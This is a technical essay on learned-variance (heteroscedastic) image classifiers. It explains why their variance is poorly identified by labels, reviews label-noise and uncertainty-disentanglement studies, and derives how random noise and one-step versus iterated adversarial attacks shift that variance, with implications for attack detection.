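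The variance can be very high without any pixel noise. For example, a perfectly sharp scan may show a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. If 60% of annotators call such digits a 1 and 40% call them a 7, a network with a margin of 2 in favour of the 1 needs a variance of about 59 to match those shares.

Researchers use the same fact when they want to raise aleatoric uncertainty on purpose. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random, in one set of clothing pictures and one of small photographs, and leaves every image as it was. (It measures aleatoric uncertainty by expected entropy, not by a learned variance.)

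The third case is grain that never occurred in training. The loss was never computed on such images, so training did not determine what variance they should get. The grain might make the network's internal features more like those of ambiguous training images, which would raise the variance, or more like those of clear ones, which would lower it.

Pixel noise reliably raises the variance only if the training set contains similar noise that makes the labels harder to predict. The annotators may have seen the noisy images and made mistakes, or they may have labelled sharp originals to which somebody later added enough noise to hide what the label depends on. In the second case every label is correct, but the network cannot predict it from the noisy image. Adding only mild noise to training images would have the opposite effect, because the network would learn to ignore it.

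### From corrupted images to unreliable labels

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows that the link between pixel noise and label noise depends strongly on the images. The researchers corrupted images in known ways and had four classifiers label the results. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, 21.5% of the labels were wrong after mild Gaussian noise and 49.2% after moderate noise. Some of these errors were not caused by the corruption. Among images that all four classifiers had labelled correctly beforehand, the figures were 14.4% and 44.7%.

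With handwritten digits, one can often see how noise changes the label. Shot noise thickens the strokes of a 4 until the open top closes and it looks like a 9. Impulse noise fills the gaps in a 5 and makes it look like an 8. But the same amount of damage to the pixels does not always produce the same amount of label noise. Changing the brightness had little effect on the mix of labels for the photographs but pushed many of the digits' labels towards a few classes.

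Heavy noise can also make labels wrong in a predictable way. Under moderate Gaussian noise, the share of photographs labeled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24.1% of the photographs with that label showed frogs. Islam and colleagues point out that these wrong labels fit the corrupted images, so a network learns them easily. Training methods that look for wrong labels among the examples with the highest loss therefore miss them. One such method, Co-Teaching, reached 65.8% accuracy on an older benchmark with 47.8% label noise, but about 45% on these images at almost the same noise rate.

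A variance head should have similar trouble detecting consistently wrong labels. If the four classifiers had labeled every grainy image a frog, the labels would have been perfectly predictable from the images. The loss would then be lowest at zero variance, even though most of the labels were wrong.

The benchmark did not include a variance head. Its labels come from classifiers, which may label an image a frog when a person would still call it a cat. The researchers found that these labels matched human ones most closely for mild weather effects and mild digital changes such as JPEG compression, and less closely for severe noise and blur. The human annotators had labelled the clean photographs, however, so nobody knows how much they would have disagreed about the corrupted ones.

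### Many variances for the same probabilities

Even when label noise is the only kind present, the labels do not determine the variance. Suppose a network outputs logits $f$ and variances $\sigma^2$ for an image, and averaging over the noise gives the class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. A second network could output the logits $\ln p_1, \dots, \ln p_K$ and no variance. Its probabilities would be

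$$\frac{e^{\ln p_c}}{\sum_k e^{\ln p_k}} = \frac{p_c}{\sum_k p_k} = p_c$$

because the $p_k$ add up to one. The two networks make the same predictions and have the same loss for every possible label, but one reports noise and the other reports none.

There are also many possibilities in between. With two classes, the approximation from the previous section gives the same probability for all of these:

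| Margin | Variance | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.73 |

In statistical terms, such a variance is not *identified*. Most training sets have one label per image, but even a thousand labels per image would not identify it, because they would only estimate the 0.73 more precisely. In general, a network with a separate variance for each of $K$ classes outputs $2K$ numbers, and the label frequencies can fix only $K - 1$ of them, or two out of six when there are three classes.

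This problem is less severe in regression. If we measure the distance to an object many times, we can estimate the mean from the average of the measurements and the variance from their scatter. Class labels have no scatter beyond what the class probabilities already determine.

The variance that training produces depends on the features the network uses, its starting weights and any penalty on large weights. The network computes its logits and variances from the same features for all images, so it cannot set the combination of the two separately for each one. If labels are unreliable for blurred images of every class, raising the variance whenever the last layer detects blur may be simpler than shrinking every margin separately.

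These influences can be useful. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, trained networks on points in three concentric rings, one ring per class, with a different amount of label noise in each. An ordinary network classified 80.4% of the points correctly, and one with a learned variance classified 85.3% correctly. The ordinary network could have represented the same probabilities, but it fitted the shape of the noisy labels, while the network with a learned variance recovered the rings.

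A learned variance of 8 has no meaning on its own. Two networks can give the same probabilities for every image and still assign the highest variance to different images.

### Whether it works anyway

A score can arguably be useful without measuring a physical quantity. If images with high learned variance are usually the ones with unreliable labels, the arbitrary scale matters little.

Satellite images are a good test because their labels are often unreliable for known reasons. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues, 2025) applied the 2020 version of the method, with a tuned temperature, to four tasks. In the landslide task, experts had mapped the slides on the ground, and their maps did not line up exactly with the radar images. In the wildfire task, the label "low danger" meant only that no fire had broken out, which can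 happen by luck even when the danger is high.

The table compares ordinary networks with networks that learn a variance. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that the network detects. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes the same two shares across all alarm thresholds.

| Task | F1, ordinary | F1, learned variance | AUPRC, ordinary | AUPRC, learned variance |
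|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| Landslides | 0.545 | 0.593 | 0.660 | 0.640 |
| Wildfire danger | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.872 | 0.883 |
| Volcanoes (ResNet-18) | 0.402 | 0.387 | 0.357 | 0.304 |
| Volcanoes (ResNet-50) | 0.436 | 0.518 | 0.437 | 0.518 |
| Volcanoes (DenseNet121) | 0.339 | 0.495 | 0.359 | 0.468 |

Most scores improved, some of the volcano scores by a lot, but the smallest volcano network got worse on both measures. The paper gives only one score per combination, so it is hard to know how much of this is luck.

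The researchers also checked whether the uncertainty is higher for images that the network predicts badly. They removed the most uncertain images in steps and calculated the average loss on the rest. The loss fell at every step for land cover and wildfires, at 78% of the steps for landslides, and at 44% for volcanoes, and it was lower overall in all four tasks. On the landslide maps, the uncertainty was highest along the edges of the slides, where the misaligned labels are.

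In these checks, however, Kondylatos and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of the logits, turned each into probabilities and used the variance of those probabilities instead of $\sigma^2$ itself. That variance depends heavily on the probability. With two classes and a little noise on the margin, the standard deviation of the sampled probability $p$ is about $p(1-p)$ times that of the margin. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Variance scales with the square of the factor, so the same learned variance produces a reported uncertainty more than 600 times smaller for the confident prediction.

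A network with the same $\sigma^2$ for every image might therefore pass the removal test, because predictions near 0.5 are more often wrong. The researchers noticed something like this in their wildfire maps, where uncertainty was high for intermediate probabilities and low near 0 and 1. They suggest that the softmax probabilities might be a reasonable substitute in that task. The study is decent evidence that training with a variance helps on noisy labels, but weaker evidence that the variance contains information missing from the probabilities.

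### Model errors in the variance

In regression, where the variance is better defined, it still includes some of the model's ignorance. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared residual, and a residual has two sources: the noise in the label and the error of the estimate. If the two are independent, Zhang and colleagues show that the learned variance is on average

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\sigma_\epsilon^2}_{\text{label noise}} + \underbrace{E\big[(y-\mu)^2\big]}_{\text{squared model error}}$$

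where $y$ is now the noise-free value and $\mu$ is the network's estimate. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the estimates are off by 2, the network learns a variance of 5.

They tested this on a wavy curve with 1,000 training points and known amounts of noise. The standard method with a Bayesian network estimated true variances of 0.5, 1 and 8 as 2.41, 3.20 and 10.35. Each estimate is about 2 too high, as expected if the model's error were added to the noise.

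Adding noise to the distance labels of indoor photographs produced the same pattern. For added variances of 0.01, 0.25 and 1, the standard method gave variances of 0.11, 0.34 and 1.09. Some of the excess of about 0.09 may come from noise already in the original labels rather than from model error.

Their remedy is to estimate the noise in each training example's label and subtract it from the label. After each update, the method rescales these noise estimates to mean zero and variance one, so the network has to learn the size of the noise separately. In theory, this removes errors that all go in the same direction. If the labels had no noise and every prediction were 2 too low, the standard variance would be 4 and the new one zero. If half the predictions were 2 too low and half 2 too high, both methods would still give 4. On the curve, the new variance estimates were 1.12, 1.87 and 9.03,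 closer to the truth but still too high.

The derivation holds the estimate fixed while the variance adapts, so it does not cover memorisation, which makes the variance too low instead of too high. The paper also covers only regression, and the formula does not apply to noise on logits. But the earlier example of the unusual cat suggests a similar effect in classification, because a higher variance reduced the loss on an image that the network had merely failed to learn.

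### Trying to separate the two uncertainties

If the learned variance also captures some epistemic uncertainty, the aleatoric and epistemic scores should be hard to tell apart in practice. A 2017 experiment by Kendall and Gal showed signs of this. They removed the most uncertain pixels from their predictions, and the accuracy curves were very similar whether they used the aleatoric or the epistemic score. They concluded that when a network models only one kind of uncertainty, that one tends to compensate for the missing one.

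Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran a much larger comparison of 18 uncertainty methods trained on ImageNet, including the learned-variance classifiers of 2017, 2021 and 2023. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of probabilities for each image, so they could split the entropy into expected entropy and mutual information. They calculated the rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods and as high as 0.99.

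Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and the network has learned less about them. The researchers estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

If a classifier's only randomness is the learned noise on its logits, the formula for splitting the entropy assigns the effect of that noise to model ignorance, although Kendall and Gal introduced the learned variance to represent noise in the data. Suppose again that the noise either adds 2 to a margin of 2 or subtracts 2 from it, giving probabilities of 0.982 and 0.5. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.57, and 0.18 of that is mutual information, which the formula counts as epistemic. Without the noise, the mutual information would be zero. The "aleatoric uncertainty" reported for such a network may therefore be the part of the entropy that the learned variance does not produce.

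Mucsányi and colleagues also compared the scores with how much people disagreed when relabelling the ImageNet photographs, which is close to a direct measure of label noise. They used whichever score worked best for each method, and nearly all the rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46. No method, including those with a learned variance, did outstandingly well.

The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, was the one clear outlier. Its scores did not correlate with human disagreement, but it was the best at recognising corrupted images. The researchers had trained it on the same kinds of corruption, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruption one level more severe. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with those of an ordinary classifier, so using two unrelated scores may work better than splitting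 one score into parts.

A later paper, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), reports more success. Its aleatoric score correlates with annotators' disagreement at 0.742 to 0.785 on one dataset, compared with 0.356 for the best older method. The model learns the ambiguity with one component and takes the epistemic score from the variance of an ensemble, so the two scores again come from separate sources, which a variance head alone does not provide.

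*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" for several quantities that can differ: the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty the model would still have after unlimited data, and the current model's expected entropy. For example, if hurried annotators labelled the training photographs and careful experts labelled the test photographs, the two sets would have different amounts of label noise. Expected entropy is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and it can be very inaccurate. A learned variance also comes from the current model, so it too may be a poor estimate of that remaining uncertainty.

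### Unfamiliar images

Kendall and Gal measured both uncertainties on images unlike the training data. They trained depth networks on the outdoor photographs of Make3D and segmentation networks on the street scenes of CamVid, then ran both kinds of network on the indoor scenes of NYUv2. They repeated this with a quarter of the training images. The figures are averages over all pixels.

| Task | Training images | Test images | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
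|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth | Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Depth | Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth | Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Segmentation | CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Segmentation | CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |
| Segmentation | Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Segmentation | Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |

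For depth, both columns are variances. For segmentation, the aleatoric column is an entropy and the epistemic column is the variance of the logits, given in thousandths, so readers can compare how the two columns change but not their sizes.

They concluded that epistemic uncertainty increases for unfamiliar data but aleatoric uncertainty does not. The depth results fit this. When the model trained on the full training set was tested on rooms instead of landscapes, the learned variance fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461, while the epistemic variance rose by 75%. The learned variance may have fallen partly because objects in rooms are closer, since the same paper reports higher aleatoric uncertainty for distant objects.

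The segmentation results fit less well because the aleatoric entropy also rose, from 0.111 to 0.264, a factor of 2.4. The epistemic measure rose much more, by a factor of 8.7. We can't tell from the entropy whether the learned variance changed, because entropy also rises when the margins shrink and the variance stays the same.

Bickford Smith and colleagues call both the table's implications and the general claim misleading. The identification problem and the case of grain absent from training both indicate that the loss does not determine what variance the network gives an unfamiliar image. The depth variance fell slightly in these experiments, but another network or dataset might give a different result.

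### Adding a measure of distance

Fortuin and colleagues wanted a classifier that handles noisy labels and becomes uncertain about unfamiliar images. On simple two-dimensional data, their network with only a learned variance was confident about a cluster of points far from the training data, much like an ordinary network. They therefore added a part that responds to distance from the training data and called the resulting model HetSNGP.

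The added part is a Gaussian process, a method that makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training inputs. When nothing similar is available, its own variance becomes large. HetSNGP applies it to the features from the network's last hidden layer and limits how far the earlier layers can distort distances, so that an unusual image does not end up with the same features as a familiar one. The variance of each logit is then a sum:

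$$\text{Var}(u_c) = \underbrace{s_c^2(x)}_{\text{distance from training data}} + \underbrace{\sigma_c^2(x)}_{\text{learned variance}}$$

The first term is small near the training data, where the learned variance dominates, and large far from that data, whatever the variance head outputs.

The order in which the network adds the two parts mattered. In the version that worked, the Gaussian process first determines the mean logits, and the network then adds the learned noise. Training uses only the Gaussian process's average prediction, and the software calculates the process's variance in the final pass through the data. One alternative simply added two random terms, and another put the learned variance directly into the Gaussian process. In both alternatives, the two parts could account for the same uncertainty, and the variance head typically accounted for as much of it as possible.

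The ImageNet results show how each part behaves under natural noise not seen in training. The corrupted images come from Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 41.9% | 0.096 |
| Learned variance only | 77.1% | 42.4% | 0.111 |
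| Distance only | 75.7% | 42.0% | 0.046 |
| Both (HetSNGP) | 76.9% | 42.8% | 0.085 |

The learned variance made the network more accurate, but on corrupted images its confidence matched its accuracy less well than an ordinary network's did. If the variance had risen with the damage to the images, one would expect a better match. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured the final probabilities and did not report the variance. When they trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, the network with only a learned variance was also less accurate than the ordinary one on corrupted images (59.0% against 60.3%), while HetSNGP reached 61.3%.

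However, the distance term did not make HetSNGP a good detector. The researchers trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used its predictive uncertainty to pick out images from other collections. The AUROC was 0.499 for the similar photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.525 for pictures of places, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

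## How random noise and attacks move the learned variance

Training does not constrain what variance a network gives an unfamiliar image. But after training, the variance is a fixed function of the pixels, like the logits, so we can calculate how a small change to the pixels affects it. The effect depends on whether the change is random or follows a gradient, and we can see why with a linear score.

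### A linear score

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the $d$ pixel values of an image, $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Random noise with a standard deviation of $s$ in each pixel adds $w \cdot n$ to the score. The average of this change is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$s\,\|w\|_2 = s\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}$$

A one-step attack that wants to raise the score adds $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts $\epsilon$ wherever it is negative. Every pixel then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total change is

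$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1 = \epsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i|$$

If all the weights have the same size $a$, then $\|w\|_2 = a\sqrt{d}$ and $\|w\|_1 = ad$. With $s = \epsilon$, the attack moves the score $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as random noise typically does. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d$ is 3,072 and the ratio is about 55. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet classifiers, the ratio is about 388.

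Suppose the cat photograph has 3,072 pixel values, the score is its margin, and each weight has a size of 0.001 per grey level. Randomly adding or subtracting 4 grey levels at each pixel value typically changes the margin by about 0.22, while choosing every sign to lower the margin reduces it by 12.3. Random noise would need to have nine times its typical effect to erase a margin of 2, but the attack lowers that margin to −10.3. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), changing each pixel by $2|w \cdot x|/\|w\|_1$ is enough to turn a linear score into its exact negative. For a margin of 2, that is 1.3 grey levels.

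Goodfellow and colleagues tried the one-step attack on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. No perturbation within the same pixel limit can do more damage to a linear classifier. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

The ratio is smaller when the weights are uneven. Weights drawn from a normal distribution give about $0.8\sqrt{d}$, or 44 for a CIFAR image. If only 100 pixel values matter and they matter equally, the ratio is 10.

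Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of the result that holds for any weights. They measure a perturbation by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The shortest successful attack on a linear classifier goes straight towards the boundary, while a random perturbation typically has only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in that direction. They show that the longest random noise that changes the label at most 1% of the time is between about $0.31\sqrt{d}$ and $1.07\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest attack.

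They checked this on a linear classifier for handwritten 4s and 5s, with each image scaled to a length of 1. The shortest attack had an average length of 0.08, and the random noise that the classifier could tolerate had an average length of 0.97. The ratio of 12 falls between the bounds for 784 pixels, which are 9 and 30. The tolerated noise was also longer on average than the distance from an image to the nearest one of the other digit, which averaged 0.72.

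The boundary between two classes may be nearly flat close to an image, even though neural networks are not linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the $\sqrt{d}$ rule holds approximately if the boundary curves little enough. They also considered an attacker who can combine only $m$ randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the best attack, which is only ten times as long with 1% of the directions. In tests with three network designs, the measured lengths were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The tests used at least 1% of the directions, so they do not cover fully random noise.

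Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, did test random noise. They trained a network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and could fool it on about 90% of the test images. They then gave each of those images 2,000 random perturbations. At five times the length of the successful attack, at least one of the 2,000 changed the label for 2.6% of the images. At ten times the length, the figure was 41%. (These are medians over several pairs of classes.)

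The gap is large, but smaller than the linear model predicts. A random perturbation ten times as long as the adversarial one typically covers 10/55, or 18%, of the distance to a flat boundary. Crossing the boundary would take a deviation about 5.5 times the typical size, so at least one of 2,000 random attempts would succeed for only roughly 3 images in 100,000. Either the attacks missed some closer errors or the boundaries curve towards the images.

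### One cause for both kinds of error

It is tempting to conclude that adversarial errors and errors under random noise are different phenomena. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that they have the same cause. If the boundary is flat and a share $\mu$ of noisy copies of an image fall on the wrong side of it, then the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

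$$r = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of $s = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $r$ is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. The noisy copies of a CIFAR image are about $0.1\sqrt{3072} = 5.54$ away from the original. An error rate of only 1% at that distance therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer.

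For most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images tested, the nearest error an attack could find was about as far away as this formula predicts. In one ImageNet example, the model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". These copies were about 31 away from the original photograph. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and a PGD attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

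They also use a theorem that does not assume a flat boundary. For a given error rate under Gaussian noise, the typical noisy image is farthest from the nearest error when the boundary is flat. So for any classifier with a 1% error rate at $s = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error. The five networks they measured were already close to this limit. Training on adversarial images improved robustness to Gaussian noise, and training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to attacks, as expected if the errors have the same cause.

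If Ford and colleagues are right, a detector can't rely on adversarial errors being in a separate region. In a two-dimensional slice through the panda photograph, an error found by random noise and one found by PGD were in the same connected region. The only difference the researchers saw in the slice was that the PGD error was closer to the clean image, which a detector normally doesn't have.

However, almost all noisy images in this example stay on the correct side of the boundary, whereas a successful attack always crosses it. With a flat boundary, $s = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, the few noisy images that cross end up only 0.034 beyond it on average, while an iterated attack can continue until its budget runs out. The noise pattern also differs, because only an attacker's signs depend on the network's gradients. A learned variance could help a detector if it responds to the distance past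 the boundary or to the noise pattern.

### The same expansion for the variance

Networks usually output the logarithm of the variance, so let $h(x) = \log\sigma^2(x)$. No published paper appears to work out how noise and attacks move this output, so the claims below about the variance head are derived and still need to be tested on a trained network.

For a small change $\delta$ to the pixels,

$$h(x+\delta) \approx h(x) + \nabla h \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

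Here $\nabla h$ contains the rate at which $h$ changes with each pixel, and $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how those rates change.

Under random noise, the first-order term behaves like the linear score. Its average is zero and its standard deviation is $s\|\nabla h\|_2$. The second-order term has an average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\text{tr}(H) = \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x_i^2}$$

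This average can differ from zero because squaring removes the signs of the noise. It is a sum over all the pixels, so small curvatures can add up. Suppose $s$ is 4 grey levels, there are 3,072 pixel values, and each first derivative has size 0.001. The spread is then 0.22. If the second derivatives average 0.00001, $h$ also shifts upward by about 0.25, which multiplies the variance by 1.28.

As with the grainy photographs discussed earlier, the shift can go in either direction, depending on the training set. (Many networks consist of linear pieces, so $H$ is zero almost everywhere. Noise can still shift the average of $h$ by pushing the image from one piece into another.)

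A one-step attack changes the pixels by $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla L)$, where $L$ is the classification loss. To first order, the change in $h$ is

$$\Delta h \approx \epsilon\,\nabla h \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L)$$

The attack's change to a pixel raises $h$ if the two gradients have the same sign there and lowers it if they have opposite signs. If the signs agree at every pixel, $h$ changes by $\epsilon\|\nabla h\|_1$, the largest possible amount. If the gradients are unrelated, the pixels' effects mostly cancel, and the attack moves the variance about as much as random noise does. The attack's $\sqrt{d}$ advantage over random noise in moving the class scores therefore applies to the variance only to the extent that the two gradients align.

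However, even a slight alignment with $\nabla h$ can change the variance substantially. If all the components of $\nabla h$ have the same size and a share $q$ of the signs agree, $h$ changes by $(2q-1)\,\epsilon\|\nabla h\|_1$. In the example with 3,072 pixel values, 55% agreement changes $h$ by 1.23, which is 5.5 times the spread from random noise and multiplies the variance by 3.4. With 45% agreement, the attack divides the variance by 3.4 instead.

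A detector measures only the final variance, not the change, so its accuracy also depends on how much the variance differs between ordinary images. If $h$ has a standard deviation of 1 across those images, an attack that raises $h$ by 1.23 would give an AUROC of about 0.8 for telling attacked images from noisy ones, provided the noise causes no average shift. If the noise also raised $h$ by 1.23, the AUROC would be close to 0.5.

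Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, compared the sign of the loss gradient with the sign of the gradient of a different kind of variance. They measured how much the class probabilities varied between dropout samples, which is an epistemic score and involves no variance head. The two gradients had the same sign at 693 of 784 pixels (88%) for one handwritten digit and at 639 (82%) for another. This is far above the 50% expected by chance, but it comes from only two images.

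### When an attack gains from more variance

For a learned variance, part of the alignment comes from the loss, because the variance affects the probability of the true class. With two classes, this probability is approximately $\text{sigmoid}(m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8})$, as derived earlier, where $m$ is the margin and $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two scores. A larger variance moves the probability closer to one half, whether it starts above or below.

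| Margin | Probability of the true class, $v = 0$ | Probability of the true class, $v = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.728 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.272 |

An attacker wants this probability to be low, so raising the variance helps while the margin is positive. Once the margin is negative, raising the variance would increase the true class's probability, so the attacker gains by lowering the variance.

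This reversal also holds without the approximation. The exact probability is the average of the sigmoid over a normal distribution centred on $m$, and its rate of change with $v$ is half the average of the sigmoid's second derivative. The second derivative is negative to the right of zero and positive to the left, with equal magnitude at equal distances from zero. If $m$ is positive, the distribution puts more weight to the right of zero, so the average is negative and the probability falls as $v$ rises. If $m$ is negative, the probability rises with $v$.

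To see how strongly this affects an attack, let $h = \log v$ and differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels:

$$\nabla L = (1-p)\,k\,\big(-\nabla m + m\,c\,\nabla h\big)$$

$$k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\pi v/8}{1+\pi v/8}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the true class. The factor $(1-p)k$ is positive, so it doesn't affect the signs the attack uses. The $-\nabla m$ term lowers the margin, and the $m\,c\,\nabla h$ term raises the variance when $m$ is positive and lowers it when $m$ is negative.

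The number $c$ is close to zero for small variances and never exceeds one half. At $m = 2$ and $v = 8$, $mc$ is 0.76, so the variance matters almost as much as the margin if their gradients are of similar size. If the components of the two gradients are independent, normally distributed and equally spread, about 71% of the signs in $\nabla L$ agree with those in $\nabla h$. At $v = 0.1$, $mc$ is 0.04 and about 51% agree.

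An attack can also move the variance indirectly, through the $-\nabla m$ term. Images near the boundary between two classes often look ambiguous, and if their training labels were unreliable, the network may have learned to give them a high variance. Lowering the margin towards zero would then raise the variance, and moving the image further into the other class would lower it again. In this case, the indirect effect works in the same direction as the direct one.

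### One large step and ten small ones

A one-step attack computes its gradient only at the clean image. If the classifier labels that image correctly, the margin is positive there, and the attack tends to raise the variance even if the step ends far beyond the decision boundary. An iterated attack recomputes the gradient at each step and can change direction after crossing the boundary.

Suppose some pixels affect only the margin and others affect only the variance. The image starts with a margin of 1.5 and a variance of 8. In each of ten small steps, the attack lowers the margin by 1 and raises or lowers $h$ by 0.2, whichever increases the loss. The one-step attack uses the whole budget at once.

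| | Margin | Variance | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 1.5 | 8.0 | 0.68 |
| After 2 small steps | −0.5 | 11.9 | 0.45 |
| After 4 small steps | −2.5 | 8.0 | 0.23 |
| After 10 small steps | −8.5 | 2.4 | 0.002 |
| One large step | −8.5 | 59 | 0.15 |

Both attacks end with the same margin, but the variance is about 25 times higher after the large step. The extra variance weakens the attack, leaving the true class with a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.002. Random noise of the same size would have very little effect. If half of 3,072 pixel values affect the margin equally and the other half affect the variance equally, the noise would typically change the margin by 0.26 and the variance by 5%.

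One-step attacks should therefore tend to raise the learned variance, and long iterated attacks should tend to lower it. In the example, an attack is "long" if it takes more than twice as many steps as it needs to cross the boundary. A detector that flags only high variances would miss the long attacks.

Experiments with other scores fit this pattern. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), the attacked network's entropy rose under FGSM and fell under PGD. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), an entropy-based detector of PGD attacks on handwritten digits first improved and then worsened as the attacks grew larger. However, entropy would follow the same pattern if the margin shrank to zero and then became strongly negative, even if the variance never changed.

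### Where the prediction may fail

The derivation treats the margin and $h$ as nearly linear over the size of each step. Some evidence supports this for class scores. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single gradient step can reverse the output of fully connected networks with random weights, and the results of Ford and colleagues suggest that trained networks often behave similarly. But they found an exception in an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which became more resistant to small attacks but not to random noise. Nobody seems to have checked whether $h$ is close to linear. The approximation is most likely to fail for large steps, so the variance of 59 in the example should not be taken literally.

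Another assumption is that the attacker differentiates the full loss, including the noise on the logits. The gradient has no $m\,c\,\nabla h$ term if the attacker uses only the mean logits or prepares the attack on a different network without a variance head. The attack may still change the variance indirectly, in a direction that depends on the network. Even with the full loss, the attacker usually has to estimate the average over the noise from random samples, and with few samples the effect of the variance on the gradient could be hard to detect.

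A network that has memorised its training labels may have a learned variance so close to zero that an attack gains almost nothing by changing it.

With more than two classes, the reversal can come later. Suppose every logit has independent noise with the same small variance $\sigma^2$. A second-order expansion of the softmax shows that the noise changes the average probability of the true class $y$ by about

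$$\sigma^2\,p_y\Big(\sum_c p_c^2 - p_y\Big)$$

where the $p_c$ are the probabilities without noise. The sum of squares can't exceed the largest probability, so more variance never helps the true class while it is in the lead. But it may continue to hurt after the true class loses the lead. For example, if the true class has a probability of 0.30, its strongest rival has 0.35, and 35 other classes have 0.01 each, the sum of squares is only 0.22. The attacker still gains from more variance, although the margin is already negative. Once the rival has a probability of 0.9, the sum is at least 0.81, and the attacker gains from less.

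The variances of individual logits can also move in different directions. Under the same expansion, more noise on the true class's logit raises that class's expected probability whenever its probability is below one half, even if it is the most probable class. An attacker might therefore lower that variance while raising the variances of other classes' logits. If the network learns covariances, as in the later classifiers of Collier and colleagues, an attack can raise $v$ by making the noise on two logits less positively correlated, without changing either variance. An experiment that records only the variance of the predicted class could miss these changes.

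The prediction also depends on where the attack starts and stops. If the classifier gets the clean image wrong, the margin starts out negative, so even a one-step attack would tend to lower the variance. Tuna and colleagues distinguish iterated attacks that stop as soon as the label changes from those that use all their steps. In the two-class example, stopping early would leave the variance at its highest point. Tuna and colleagues also suggest that their dropout score can peak some way beyond the boundary. If a learned variance did the same, a moderately long attack might still raise it.

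The least certain assumption is that the indirect effect points the same way as the direct one. Class labels do not identify the variance, so a network could give clear images a margin of 4 and a variance of 40, and ambiguous images a margin and variance both near zero. Lowering the margin would then lower the variance from the first step, and a strong enough effect would outweigh the gain from raising the variance. Two networks with the same class probabilities could therefore respond to the same one-step attack in opposite ways.

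## Experiments that compare adversarial images with noisy ones

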